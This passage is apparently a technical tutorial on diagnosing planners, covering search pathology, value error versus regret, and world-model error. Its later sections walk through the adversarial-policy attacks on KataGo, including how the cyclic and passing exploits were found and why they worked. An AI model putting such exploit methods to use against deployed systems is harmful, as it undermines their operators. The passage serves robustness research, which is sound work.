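With reward 1 and a correct evaluator, more search raises both V and R, but the cup still breaks because the planner has found a better way to earn a badly chosen reward. If all three scores rise, too little search was limiting the planner. If V stops rising, either there are no plans left that the planner would score higher or its search keeps returning to the same ones, and a larger budget for the same kind of search won't help.

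When Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger on Metaworld, V improved without R for one of the world models. Predicted costs got better in nearly every task, but the planner solved no more of them. Something similar happens with decision trees, which classify things by a series of simple tests. The algorithm that builds a tree usually adds whichever test looks best at the moment, but it can also look several tests ahead. In an example from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), looking ahead raised accuracy on the training data from 85% to 90%. On new data, though, such trees are usually about as accurate as ordinary ones, and sometimes less so.

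### When the curves mislead

If the reward and the evaluator are both wrong, the evaluator error can hide the reward error. Suppose the robot uses reward 1, which ignores breakage, and its larger search also finds a staircase. The evaluator expects the stairs to take 2 minutes, but they take 8 and the cup breaks. V rises from 4 to 8, R falls from 4 to 2, and the tester rightly blames the evaluator. After the evaluator is repaired, the robot takes the fast corridor, earns 7 and breaks the cup again. Only curves drawn after the repair would show V and R rising together while U falls.

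U can also improve while R gets worse. This happens under reward 1 with the evaluator that wrongly predicts a crowd in the fast corridor. When a larger search adds the slow route, V rises from 2 to 4, R falls from 7 to 4, and the cup starts arriving intact. The curves correctly show an evaluator error, but if only the evaluator were repaired, the planner would return to the fast corridor and the cup would break again.

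A flat R is harder to interpret than a falling one, because there may have been no better plan to find. If all the candidates are equally good, the optimizer's curse alone makes the winner's V rise with the number of candidates, while R stays flat. The evaluator is noisy in this case, but a more accurate one would not raise R. A reference plan with a higher R would show that improvement was possible.

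R may also look flat because it averages tasks that improved with tasks that got worse. If a planner gains 5 points on half its tasks through better search and loses 5 on the other half through evaluator errors, its average doesn't change. Plotting each type of task separately will often reveal both effects.

The curves cover only the budgets tested. In Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiments, keeping 10 candidates instead of 1 gave slightly better translations, and a tester who stopped there would have missed the collapse in quality under exact search. For language models that look ahead while reasoning, *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives a best number of look-ahead steps, which depends on how far the reasoning has progressed and is not always the largest.

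Evenly spread noise cannot explain such a fall in R. If every plan's error is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, a plan with a higher V still has a higher R on average, so R keeps rising, only more slowly than V. When the planner picks the top-scoring candidate, a clear fall in R therefore means that the evaluator makes larger errors on the kinds of plans that the wider search finds. This reasoning fails in games with an opponent, where small errors spread evenly over all positions can make deeper search worse.

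### How small errors grow in a game tree

Chess programs traditionally use minimax, which works scores back up the tree by assuming that each side picks its best move. Searching deeper replaces the evaluator's direct score for each candidate move with one worked back from later positions, but it adds no candidate moves. There is therefore no particular reason for V to rise, and researchers plot only R, usually as the share of correct moves.

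Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently tried to explain mathematically why deeper search helps, but both found that it did harm in their models. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions increasingly random. The effect became known as search pathology.

Two moves per position are enough to see how it works. Every position is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. It is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Let k be the share of lost positions. If this share is the same at every level of the tree and the two successors are independent, then

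k = (1 − k)²

which gives k = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. (With a different share at the bottom of a tall tree, the outcome at the top is almost certain in advance, so there is little left to decide.)

Suppose the evaluator misjudges 5% of won positions and 5% of lost ones at the bottom of the search tree. One level up, the error rate depends on how many good moves the position has.

| Position one level up | Share of all positions | How the search misjudges it | Chance |
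|---|---|---|---|
| Lost, no good move | k = 38.2% | It misjudges at least one of two successors | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% |
| Won, one good move | 2k(1 − k) = 47.2% | It misses the good move and judges the bad one correctly | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% |
| Won, two good moves | k² = 14.6% | It misses both good moves | 0.05² = 0.25% |

The overall error is 0.382 × 9.75% + 0.472 × 4.75% + 0.146 × 0.25%, or about 6.0%. The search has raised the error from 5%, mainly because a lost position looks won if either of its successors is misjudged.

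For a small error e, the squared terms hardly matter and the error one level up is

2k(2 − k) × e ≈ 1.24e

The average error grows by this factor with each further level until it is too large for the approximation to hold. If we start from 5% and repeat the full calculation, the error is 7.3% after two levels, 12.3% after five and about 27% after ten. A player would misjudge 5% of the positions one move ahead by applying the evaluator to them directly, but more than a quarter of them by searching ten levels further.

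The error grows faster when each position has more moves. With b moves, k solves k = (1 − k)ᵇ, and each level multiplies the error by bk/(1 − k). With ten moves, k is 0.165 and the error nearly doubles at each level.

### Pearl's game

The model assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate everywhere. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) tested whether the problem disappears if the evaluator improves towards the end of the game, using a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, with the first player cutting vertically and the second horizontally. When one square is left, the player who moved last wins if it is a 1 and loses if it is a 0. Nau marked 38.2% of the squares with a 1 so that both players had a reasonable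 chance of winning.

The evaluator counts the 1s that remain, and it becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. In positions where one move wins and the other loses, picking a move directly by this count is correct 60% of the time with 14 moves left and 90% with 4 moves left.

Nau also devised a variant, the incremental game, with the same moves and evaluator. Each move in the game tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square is a 1 only if the values along the path to it add up to more than 0. A position's strength therefore changes by one step at a time, so neighbouring positions usually have similar prospects, whereas in Pearl's game their prospects are unrelated.

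The table gives the share of correct decisions with 14 moves left. Nau calculated the figures for Pearl's game exactly and simulated 3,200 incremental games.

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a search to depth 12 is no better than chance, even though it evaluates nearly finished boards. A search to depth 13 is perfect, because the boards it reaches have two squares left and the count evaluates those without error. A tester who plotted performance only up to depth 12 would see a steady decline and could not tell that one more level would make the search perfect.

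The decline depends on both the evaluator and the game, so the curve alone does not show that the evaluator is unusually bad. Nau concluded that no defect in the evaluator was to blame, and suspected that many other reasonable evaluators would behave the same way. For deciding what to repair, this is only partly right. A minimax search with a perfect evaluator always finds a winning move when there is one, so the decline requires some evaluator error. But the same evaluator also made errors in the incremental game, and there the curve rose.

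### Why chess programs mostly escape

Chess programs became strong by searching as deeply as they could, even when that meant using a cruder evaluator, so chess must differ from these models. According to Sadikov and colleagues, two 1982 articles, one by Beal and one by Bratko and Gams, gave the same explanation that Nau's incremental game supports, which is that the values of neighbouring positions in real games are related. For example, a player who is a queen ahead is usually still winning after any of several moves.

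The two-move calculation shows why this helps. The 4.75% error applies to won positions with only one good move. If every won position had two good moves, the search would have to miss both to misjudge the position, and the error would be 0.25%. Lost positions would still have an error of 9.75% at that level, but one level further up the errors would be 0.5% for lost positions and 0.95% for won ones, well below the original 5%. Real games lie between this extreme and complete independence.

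Games can also end early. According to *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, the pathology disappears if each position ends the game with a probability above a certain threshold. A finished game has a known result, so the search includes some scores with no error.

Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, showed that neither of these properties is necessary. They replaced win and loss with a real number for how far a position favours one side, and gave the evaluator a normally distributed error of the same size at every depth. A single move changes the true value by a limited amount, so if the current position is close to even, the positions a few moves away are too, while those deeper in the tree may be clearly won or lost. In these deeper positions, an error of the same size is less likely to turn a win into a loss. With a standard deviation of 1, for example,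 the evaluator puts a position on the wrong side of zero 31% of the time when its true value is 0.5 and 2.3% of the time when it is 2. In their model, this improvement outweighs the growth of errors as minimax backs values up the tree.

In Pearl's game, the evaluator also got better with depth, but the decisions got worse. The two results are compatible if the evaluator's improvement helps only when it outpaces the growth of errors, which it didn't do in Pearl's game until the last two moves.

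*Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek's later summary of this work, gives the conditions under which the pathology returns. If positions can take only a few distinct values, minimax eliminates the extreme values until two are left, and the model again has only wins and losses. This happens faster when there are many moves per position, and it doesn't happen when neighbouring positions have related values. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) later combined the competing explanations into the same three factors: the number of moves per position, how similar neighbouring positions are, and how many distinct scores the evaluator can give.

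The protection is incomplete, even in real games. Nau and colleagues found pathology in certain parts of chess and in versions of the board game kalah. In *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue that every game that either side can win must have sections where deeper search is worse. They modified minimax to recognize these sections and stop early. A program's average results can therefore improve with depth while its play gets worse in some types of position, which is another reason to plot the types separately.

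### Planners without an opponent

A route-finder or a robot usually has no opponent, so its search takes the best successor at every level. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko, Li and colleagues, 2003) gives a counterexample to the long-held assumption that this is safe. The evaluator in the counterexample has both properties that designers usually want. It is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal, and consistent, meaning that its estimate of the total cost never falls from one position to the next.

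The example is a tree with two branches whose true costs are 1 and 1.02. The estimate for each position is a random number between the estimate for the position above it and its own true cost. If the estimate at the root is a random number between 0 and 1, a search one level deep picks the more expensive branch with probability

½(1 − 0.02 ln 51) ≈ 0.461

According to Luštrek's *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, a search two levels deep chooses the worse branch with probability 0.486. Luštrek explains that the deeper search scores each branch by whichever of its two ends looks cheaper. The ends of the worse branch have almost the same cost, so there are two chances of a low estimate. The better branch has one cheap end and one expensive end, and the expensive one seldom looks cheap enough to affect the score. Because the estimates never fall from one position to the next, searching deeper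 raises the scores of both branches. The worse branch's score rises less because it has two chances of a low estimate, so the better branch loses some of its apparent advantage. When Luštrek raised the cost of the expensive end to 3, the deeper search's error rose to 0.507, and when he lowered it to 1, the error fell to 0.426 and the pathology disappeared.

Bulitko's group designed this tree to produce the effect, and the wrong branch is only 2% worse than the right one. But Luštrek notes that Bulitko later saw pathology in the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, with a neural network as the evaluator.

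Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, looked for the effect on maps from a commercial role-playing game. A character had to get around obstacles to a goal 90 to 100 steps away. It searched d moves ahead, went to the most promising position at the edge of the searched area, and searched again from there. It also learned to get out of dead ends by raising its estimates of the distance to the goal wherever they were too low. The researchers gave it 1,000 problems on five maps and ran each problem at search depths from 1 to 10.

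Deeper search usually helped, but not reliably. In 92.8% of the problems, at least one of the nine increases in depth made the path longer. If depth made no difference, about half of the increases would lengthen the path, but on average only about 2.4 of the nine did.

The researchers then checked individual positions on the maps to see whether searching deeper ever turned a correct move into a wrong one. It did in only 3.9% of them. Something about how the character used its searches had to explain the rest, so the researchers varied the set-up to find out what. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the share of wrong moves rose at least once as depth increased.

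| Set-up | Problems with some pathology |
|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7% |
| Pessimistic cost estimates (too high instead of too low) | 86.1% |
| Moves judged as if no learning had taken place | 70.4% |
| New search after every move | 34.7% |
| Same positions at every depth, taken from the character's own paths, no learning | 23.2% |
| Same positions at every depth, chosen at random, no learning | 16.9% |

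The largest cause of the pathology was how often the character searched. With a depth of 10 it planned once every ten steps, while with a depth of 1 it planned at every step. When it searched after every move at all depths, most of the pathology disappeared, and paths became 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter for depths above 1. Learning was another cause, because a character with a short look-ahead revisits the same places more often and benefits more from its corrected estimates.

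The evaluator's bias also contributed. Its estimates were too low, and a search for the lowest cost favours positions whose estimates are much too low. Estimates that were too high by the same amount gave nearly optimal paths, but more problems then showed severe pathology. The researchers also used the true distances to produce these estimates, and a real planner would not have them.

So most of the falls in this study came from changes that accompanied the extra depth. To learn about the evaluator from the curves, a tester has to keep the replanning interval and the learning the same at every budget.

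An unfinished search can also make greater depth look harmful. *Depth or Description?* (2026) studied a planner that decides which pieces of information to ask for before it classifies something. With a limit of 32,768 simulated steps per decision, looking two queries ahead gave 99.5% accuracy and looking three ahead gave 61.5%. The shallower search had time to examine all 51 possible first queries. The deeper one didn't finish examining even one, so the planner fell back on a simple greedy choice. The paper then let the planner complete a shallow search first and go deeper only if time remained. Accuracy at depth 3 rose by 38 points and matched depth 2. (A version with a different scoring rule fell from 77.5% to 56.5%, and the paper did not repeat the check for it.)

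### Monte Carlo tree search

Many learned planners, including the Go program AlphaGo, use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time and spends more effort on moves that look good. In UCT, the most common version, the search goes down the tree from the current position, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

average score so far + c√(ln n / m)

where n is the number of visits to the position and m the number of visits to the move. The second term favours moves that the search has seldom tried, and the constant c determines how strongly. On reaching a new position, the search evaluates it and adds the score to the averages of all the moves that led there. When the budget runs out, the planner plays the move with the highest average.

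Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether Monte-Carlo tree search can also get worse with more search. They invented a family of artificial games in which one setting, the critical rate, controls how easily a player can lose a winning position. In such a position, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate.

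To make the evaluator realistic, they took its scores from the chess program Stockfish. They collected Stockfish's direct evaluations of about 100,000 positions for each of two sampling methods and grouped them by whether a deep search found the position won or lost. They then drew scores at random from the matching group. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games, up to 50 moves deep, and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions. They measured the share of correct first moves at each budget, divided by the share at a budget of 10.

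With a critical rate of 1, more search made decisions worse at every tested value of c and every tested number of moves per position. With a rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves or c was large. With a rate of 0.5, it almost never happened. In some settings the planner made good decisions with a tree of 100 positions and worse ones with a tree of 10,000, so it was not simply bad at these games.

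They also proved that UCT can fail in this way with a perfect evaluator. If the critical rate is 1 and

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

where N is the budget, UCT explores so evenly that it fills in the tree level by level. Suppose each position has two moves. One level below the winning move, all the positions are won for the planner, compared with half of those below the losing move. At the next level the shares are 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%, and the gap keeps halving. UCT averages over all of these positions, so the larger the tree, the more alike the two moves look, even though every single score is correct.

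The theorem requires a very large c, about 8,500 for a budget of 1,000, whereas a common choice is 1.4. But the experiments produced pathology at much lower values than the theorem requires. The theorem matters for diagnosis because it describes a fall that no improvement in the evaluator could prevent. The fall is caused by averaging the scores and exploring too evenly, and minimax applied to the same perfect scores would choose correctly.

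It is less clear how much of this applies to real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess by comparing deep Stockfish searches before and after each move, using about 20,000 positions per sampling method. Between 40% and 50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9, so chess has many unforgiving positions like those in which more search made UCT play worse in their artificial games. But these are mixed with forgiving ones, and the study did not show that UCT plays chess worse with more search. UCT showed few signs of pathology on Pearl's game, although the boards had to be small.

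Minimax also got worse with depth in their games once the critical rate reached about 0.7, even with the finely graded Stockfish scores, so having many distinct scores is not enough to prevent pathology. In the model of Luštrek and colleagues, minimax avoided pathology because the evaluator was more accurate deep in the tree than near the top, which is not the case in these games.

Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting UCT's accuracy against its search budget before relying on it. This is similar to the three-curve test, but it uses only R.

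### What a falling reward curve proves

If R falls by more than chance would explain as the search budget grows, the extra search has led the planner to worse plans, and adding more of the same search is unlikely to fix the problem. Finding the cause requires further checks, most of which take little work compared with retraining an evaluator.

| Possible cause of the fall | How to check |
|---|---|
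| The larger search ran out of time | Record how much of it finished, and let the planner use the last completed depth |
| The planner replans less often or learns less at higher budgets | Fix the replanning interval and switch off learning |
| Averaging hides good moves | Keep the position scores and combine them by minimax |
| The evaluator misjudges positions | Compare its scores with true values at the positions the larger search reaches |

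In the game models, the reward is a win, which is also the goal, so only the evaluator, the search or the game itself can be at fault. When a planner is trained on a reward that is less certain to match the goal, the reward can also be at fault. A fall in R doesn't show that this reward is sound, and the U curve has to be redrawn once R has stopped falling.

A rising curve shows only that the evaluator's errors did not outweigh the benefits of search on the tasks and budgets tested. The evaluator may still be wrong about whole classes of positions that are rare in the test set or that the search has not reached. To find these errors, the tester needs positions whose true values are known.

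## Checking the evaluator against known values

Games with fixed rules can supply positions with known values. Winning is both the reward and the goal, so the reward can't be at fault. The true value of a position, V*, is the result when both sides play perfectly. It is 1 if the player to move wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if that player loses.

In small games, a solver can calculate V* exactly by working back from finished positions, a method called retrograde analysis. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) used this method to check a neural network on two chess endgames. A bug in the solver would look like an error in the network, so the paper built a solver that shared no code or data with the network. Before using the solver, it checked the number of positions against an independent count, and the longest forced mate against a figure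 from a 1970 doctoral thesis.

### Value error and regret

Two measurements show different things about an evaluator. The mean absolute value error is how far its scores are from the true values on average:

value error = average of |V*(s) − V(s)|

Regret is how much the player loses by following the evaluator:

regret = average of (true value of the best move − true value of the chosen move)

Suppose a player has four moves, of which one wins, one draws and two lose. Evaluator A scores every move 0.5 too high. Evaluator B scores the losing moves correctly but scores the win too low and the draw too high.

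| | True value | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Move 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Move 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Move 4 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Value error | | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Regret | | 0 | 1 |

Evaluator B has the smaller value error, but a planner that uses it misses a win. Evaluator A's constant bias raises its value error but doesn't change the order of the moves.

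A constant bias is harmless only if it affects every score being compared. When a move ends the game, the program takes its score from the rules, without the bias. If the evaluator scored every unfinished position 1.2 too low for the player, a move that wins later would score 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the program would choose an immediate draw, which scores 0.

The evaluator's largest error limits the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best move. If no move's score is off by more than e, a planner that picks the highest-scoring move loses at most 2e, because the evaluator can overrate the chosen move by at most e and underrate the best move by at most e. When the only results are wins, draws and losses, worth 1, 0 and -1, a planner whose evaluator's errors are always below 0.5 therefore always picks a move with the best possible result. A low average error doesn't guarantee this,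 because a few errors can still be large.

### Swapping one evaluator for another

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses both measurements to compare two ways of training an evaluator. AlphaZero plays against itself using Monte Carlo tree search and trains its value network to predict each game's final result. Approximate value iteration (AVI) trains the network without tree search, to match the best score found by looking one move ahead.

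The researchers had exact solvers for Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. Connect Four has about 4.5 × 10¹² positions, and its solver evaluates any of them in less than a second. In Hex, players place stones on a board of hexagons and try to connect their own two sides. The 7×7 version has about 10²² positions, and its solver takes less than a minute per position on average. The researchers measured value error and regret on 3,000 Connect Four positions, half from random play and half from nearly perfect play, and on 445 Hex positions from random play.

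AVI had lower value error than AlphaZero in both games, even when AlphaZero trained with 512 search simulations per move. Part of this gap may come from what the two networks learn to predict. AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of games between imperfect players, so it may correctly predict a loss from a position that perfect play would win, and value error counts that prediction as a mistake.

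The better evaluator did not always win more games. On a scale from −1 to 1, AVI averaged 0.38 against the strongest AlphaZero version in Hex but −0.09 in Connect Four. AVI looked only one move ahead, which took at most 49 network evaluations per move in Hex and 7 in Connect Four, compared with 512 for AlphaZero. The two programs differed in both evaluator and search, so these matches can't show how much each difference contributed to the results.

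The researchers separated the two with a swap test they call cross-inference. They replaced AlphaZero's value network with AVI's and left its search, number of simulations and policy network (which suggests moves to explore) unchanged. The program then played a perfect opponent from 406 Connect Four openings and 128 Hex openings. They counted a game as an error if the program's result was worse than the opening's true value.

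The swap reduced the error rate in both games at every search budget tested. Nothing else changed, so the original network's evaluations caused the additional errors. AVI's network also did better on Connect Four using plain minimax without the policy network. Deeper search helped both networks, but AVI's still did better.

A swap measures the difference between two evaluators, both of which may contain errors. With a fast enough solver, a tester could use the true values in the search instead. Any remaining failures would come from the search.

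The swap test also works in games without a solver. For Othello and 9×9 Go, Boige and colleagues used MiniZero, a published program of the AlphaZero type, with 200 simulations per move. AVI lost to MiniZero when searching one move ahead, but MiniZero became stronger when it used AVI's value network. AVI's weakness in these games was therefore its shallow search, not its evaluator. Without a solver, the researchers could not tell how far either program was from perfect play. The combined program is also impractical as a player because it has to run two networks for each position.

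### Prediction errors that change decisions

When a planner relies on a world model, the tester can compare the model's predictions with what happens. But average prediction error, like value error, includes mistakes that don't affect decisions.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in an 8×8 grid where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe colours and moving objects. They computed a table of exact values for all 16,384 combinations of the six numbers that matter. Their planner looked up its predicted states in this table, so its evaluations could be wrong only if its predictions were wrong.

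They then added noise to an otherwise perfect world model, either to the relevant numbers or to the irrelevant ones. They measured total prediction error by averaging the squared errors on all twelve numbers over ten predicted steps. Their alternative, decision-relevant prediction error, weights the numbers by their importance:

average over steps of Σ wⱼ × (predicted value of number j − actual value)²

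The weights add up to 1, and wⱼ is 0 for any number that has no effect on the task.

| World model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The last two models have almost the same total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. Across 48 models with different amounts of noise, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for decision-relevant error. In a set of 24 such models, the correlation was the same when all the relevant numbers had equal weight, so a tester may only need to know which facts matter.

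Even errors in relevant numbers can be harmless. The planner rounds predicted positions to the nearest square, which removes errors of less than half a square. Success stayed high while the noise was small, then collapsed once the noise regularly moved the predicted agent into the wrong square. The problem was worse when the planner looked further ahead, because the noise accumulated with each predicted step.

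The task determines which facts are relevant. In a second task, a colour showed which of two goals was safe. A model with noisy colour predictions succeeded 97% of the time on the original task but 82% on the new one. A model with similar noise in its predictions of a number irrelevant to both tasks succeeded 97% of the time on each.

The new measure was much less useful for world models learned from data. Neither measure reliably ranked seven such models. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error, which was trained without the irrelevant numbers, succeeded only 4% of the time because its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data.

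Another model had learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the model predicted a value of 0.19 for whether the agent had it, but the door opened only at 0.5 or above. The planner therefore never predicted that the agent would get through the door, and it failed every time. The model's total error was similar to that of models that succeeded 97% of the time. To catch such a failure, a tester has to measure errors at the events a plan depends on, because averages give rare events little weight.

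### When search compensates for a poor evaluator

A planner can also make good decisions with an evaluator that is wrong about important facts. Yu found this in *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a program for competitive Pokémon battles in which each side has two Pokémon on the field. The players choose actions at the same time, chance affects the results, and each player has hidden information.

No solver covers the whole game, but Yu found positions whose values search alone could establish. The search followed the possible continuations as far as it could and assigned arbitrary scores of −1, 0 or 1 to the unfinished positions where it stopped. If the result was the same whichever scores it used, the value did not depend on any evaluator, and Yu counted it as certified.

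Yu then generated 129 pairs of positions that differ in one fact, such as which side is faster. That difference turns a certain win into a certain loss, so the true values in each pair are about 2 apart. For much of the program's development, the network's own scores differed by only 0.05 to 0.14 on average. With search, the program still chose the right move in 11 to 14 of 14 hand-built positions, depending on the version.

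Search corrected the network most reliably near the end of a battle, where it could reach finished games and use their actual results. Yu tested 33 late positions whose true value lay within a known range. The worst network's own scores were outside the range 79% of the time, but after a moderate search the program's estimates were inside it for every network tested. Searches only one turn deep did not correct the network, and their errors still correlated with the network's errors at between 0.40 and 0.86.

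Early in a battle, the search can't reach the end, so the program has to rely on the network. An early version of the network overrated positions from its own games by an average of 0.28 on the first two turns, but by only 0.01 after the seventh. More training and deeper search did not eliminate the overrating on early turns.

To test whether the training targets were responsible, Yu retrained the part of a later network that produces the value, using only game results. The retrained part still gave certified losses an average score of 0.22, when the correct score was −1. Yu concluded that the program's games against itself included too few positions of this kind.

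### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Full-sized Go has roughly 10¹⁷² positions, too many for a solver. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed another way to find evaluator errors. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see or change the weights.

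In Go, players surround territory with stones and capture a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large group that formed a closed loop, then surrounded and captured it. Such loops are rare in normal play. The adversary was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

KataGo combines a policy network and a value network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its search budget is the number of visits per move, which is roughly the number of positions it adds to its search tree.

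| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against a version of KataGo that had a patch for an earlier attack and played at 4,096 visits. The researchers estimated that KataGo at this setting was already much stronger than the best human players. A search of 10 million visits took more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

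KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. In one game, a simple move at any time before the adversary's move 189 would have saved the group and kept the win. That move serves as the reference plan. KataGo scored its losing choice higher, so this is an evaluator error.

The researchers also tested how much KataGo would benefit from more search. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The team then searched these positions again with more visits.

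| Visits | Positions in which KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

Search helps here, unlike in the games with search pathology, because it can reach positions after the capture, where the network can tell which side is ahead. But if the capture is many moves away, the search has to find the whole sequence while the network keeps rating the group as safe. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, even 1 billion visits did not produce the right move.

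The adversary also learned to set its traps further ahead. In 25 of its wins against weaker searches, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

These tests of single positions are better evidence about search than the falling win rates. The adversary planned its moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions of KataGo's replies became less accurate as KataGo searched more. Some of the fall in its win rate may therefore come from the adversary's mistakes. An older version of the adversary won all its test games when it fully simulated KataGo's search, but this took far more computation.

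### Locating the misjudgment

Wang, Gleave and colleagues plotted how well KataGo predicted the result at each stage of the game, to see when it went wrong. They used the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. If KataGo predicts a 50% chance of winning, the loss is 0.69 whoever wins, but if it predicts a 99% chance and is beaten, the loss is 4.6.

In the games the adversary won, KataGo's loss was high for most of the game. It came close to its normal level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's own estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

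The loss can be high even when KataGo evaluated the position on the board correctly. Before its last chance to save the group, KataGo's prediction of a win was correct for perfect play but wrong given its own future moves. After that point, the game was lost however KataGo played, so the prediction was wrong by both standards. Interpreting the loss curve therefore requires the expert's analysis of when the game was lost.

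To find the cause of the misjudgment, the researchers made small changes to positions that contained a loop. They moved a single stone or swapped the colours of one or two stones, which broke the loop but left the best move and the safety of every group unchanged. The score changed by at most one point, not enough to affect who was winning. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions very differently after the change. This method needs no solver, because the true values are the same and any large difference between the evaluations must be an error. Yu's pairs test for the opposite fault, where the true values differ but the evaluations barely change.

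The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers that each of its roughly 40 layers computes, for positions with and without a loop. In layer 26, a few channels (sets of activations with one number for each point on the board) differed across the whole board. They found nothing similar in earlier layers. The layer 26 channels showed no unusual difference when the researchers moved a stone near a loop that was already broken.

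The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the network with a later version trained on positions with loops. The differences between the two versions became pronounced from about layer 21.

This evidence shows which channels respond to loops, but not that they cause the error. The researchers did not test whether altering the channels improved KataGo's judgment, and they suggest that the cause may lie in an earlier layer. KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed that information travels around the loop and the network counts the same liberties several times, so it judges the group to be safer than it is. Nobody had confirmed this explanation when the paper appeared.

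Other networks made the same error. The adversary won 6% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, without training against it, and a human expert learned the method and beat several programs. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a program that had the same weakness even though it used a different type of network, a vision transformer. Later versions of KataGo were trained on loops but remained vulnerable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new cyclic attack that won 56% of games against one of these versions at 65,536 visits.

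### The passing attack

The researchers' first attack on KataGo worked differently, and whether it exposed an evaluator error or a reward error depends on how winning is defined. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones through the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search.

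KataGo had trained under computer rules, which score the board automatically. Under these rules, the adversary's scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them. Human players would normally agree that these stones could not escape capture and remove them before counting, so KataGo would win easily.

If the goal is to win under the computer rules, the fault is an evaluator error. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move but won only 3. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's value network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the true rate was 98.8%, so a network could learn to judge these positions correctly.

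To confirm that passing caused the losses, the researchers changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass when passing might affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games.

A small search also exposed this error. If KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply, the game ends and the search gets the result from the rules. At 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Simulating KataGo's search raised it to 88%, but at 16 visits even that adversary won only 8% of games. The cyclic attack still worked against much larger searches because the capture was more moves away.

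If the goal is to win under ordinary human scoring, KataGo had won these games and passing was not a mistake. The evaluator still mispredicted the training reward R, but its confidence matched the intended goal U. In that case the error is in R, which scored these wins as losses.

Some people suspected that KataGo passed because it was following human conventions. The researchers replied that they had turned off its options for human-style play and that it lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to use. This supports the verdict of evaluator error for a program meant to play under computer rules. Correcting the evaluator would be the wrong repair for a program meant to play people, because the patched KataGo kept playing after the game was clearly decided, which the researchers said frustrated human opponents.

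## Locating the error when a verifier guides a language model

In Go, an expert had to judge when KataGo's games were lost. Judging a language model's unfinished solution is easier when the mathematics problem has a known answer. A tester can have the model finish the solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. That share estimates the unfinished solution's true value, which the tester can compare with the verifier's score.

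### How a verifier steers the search

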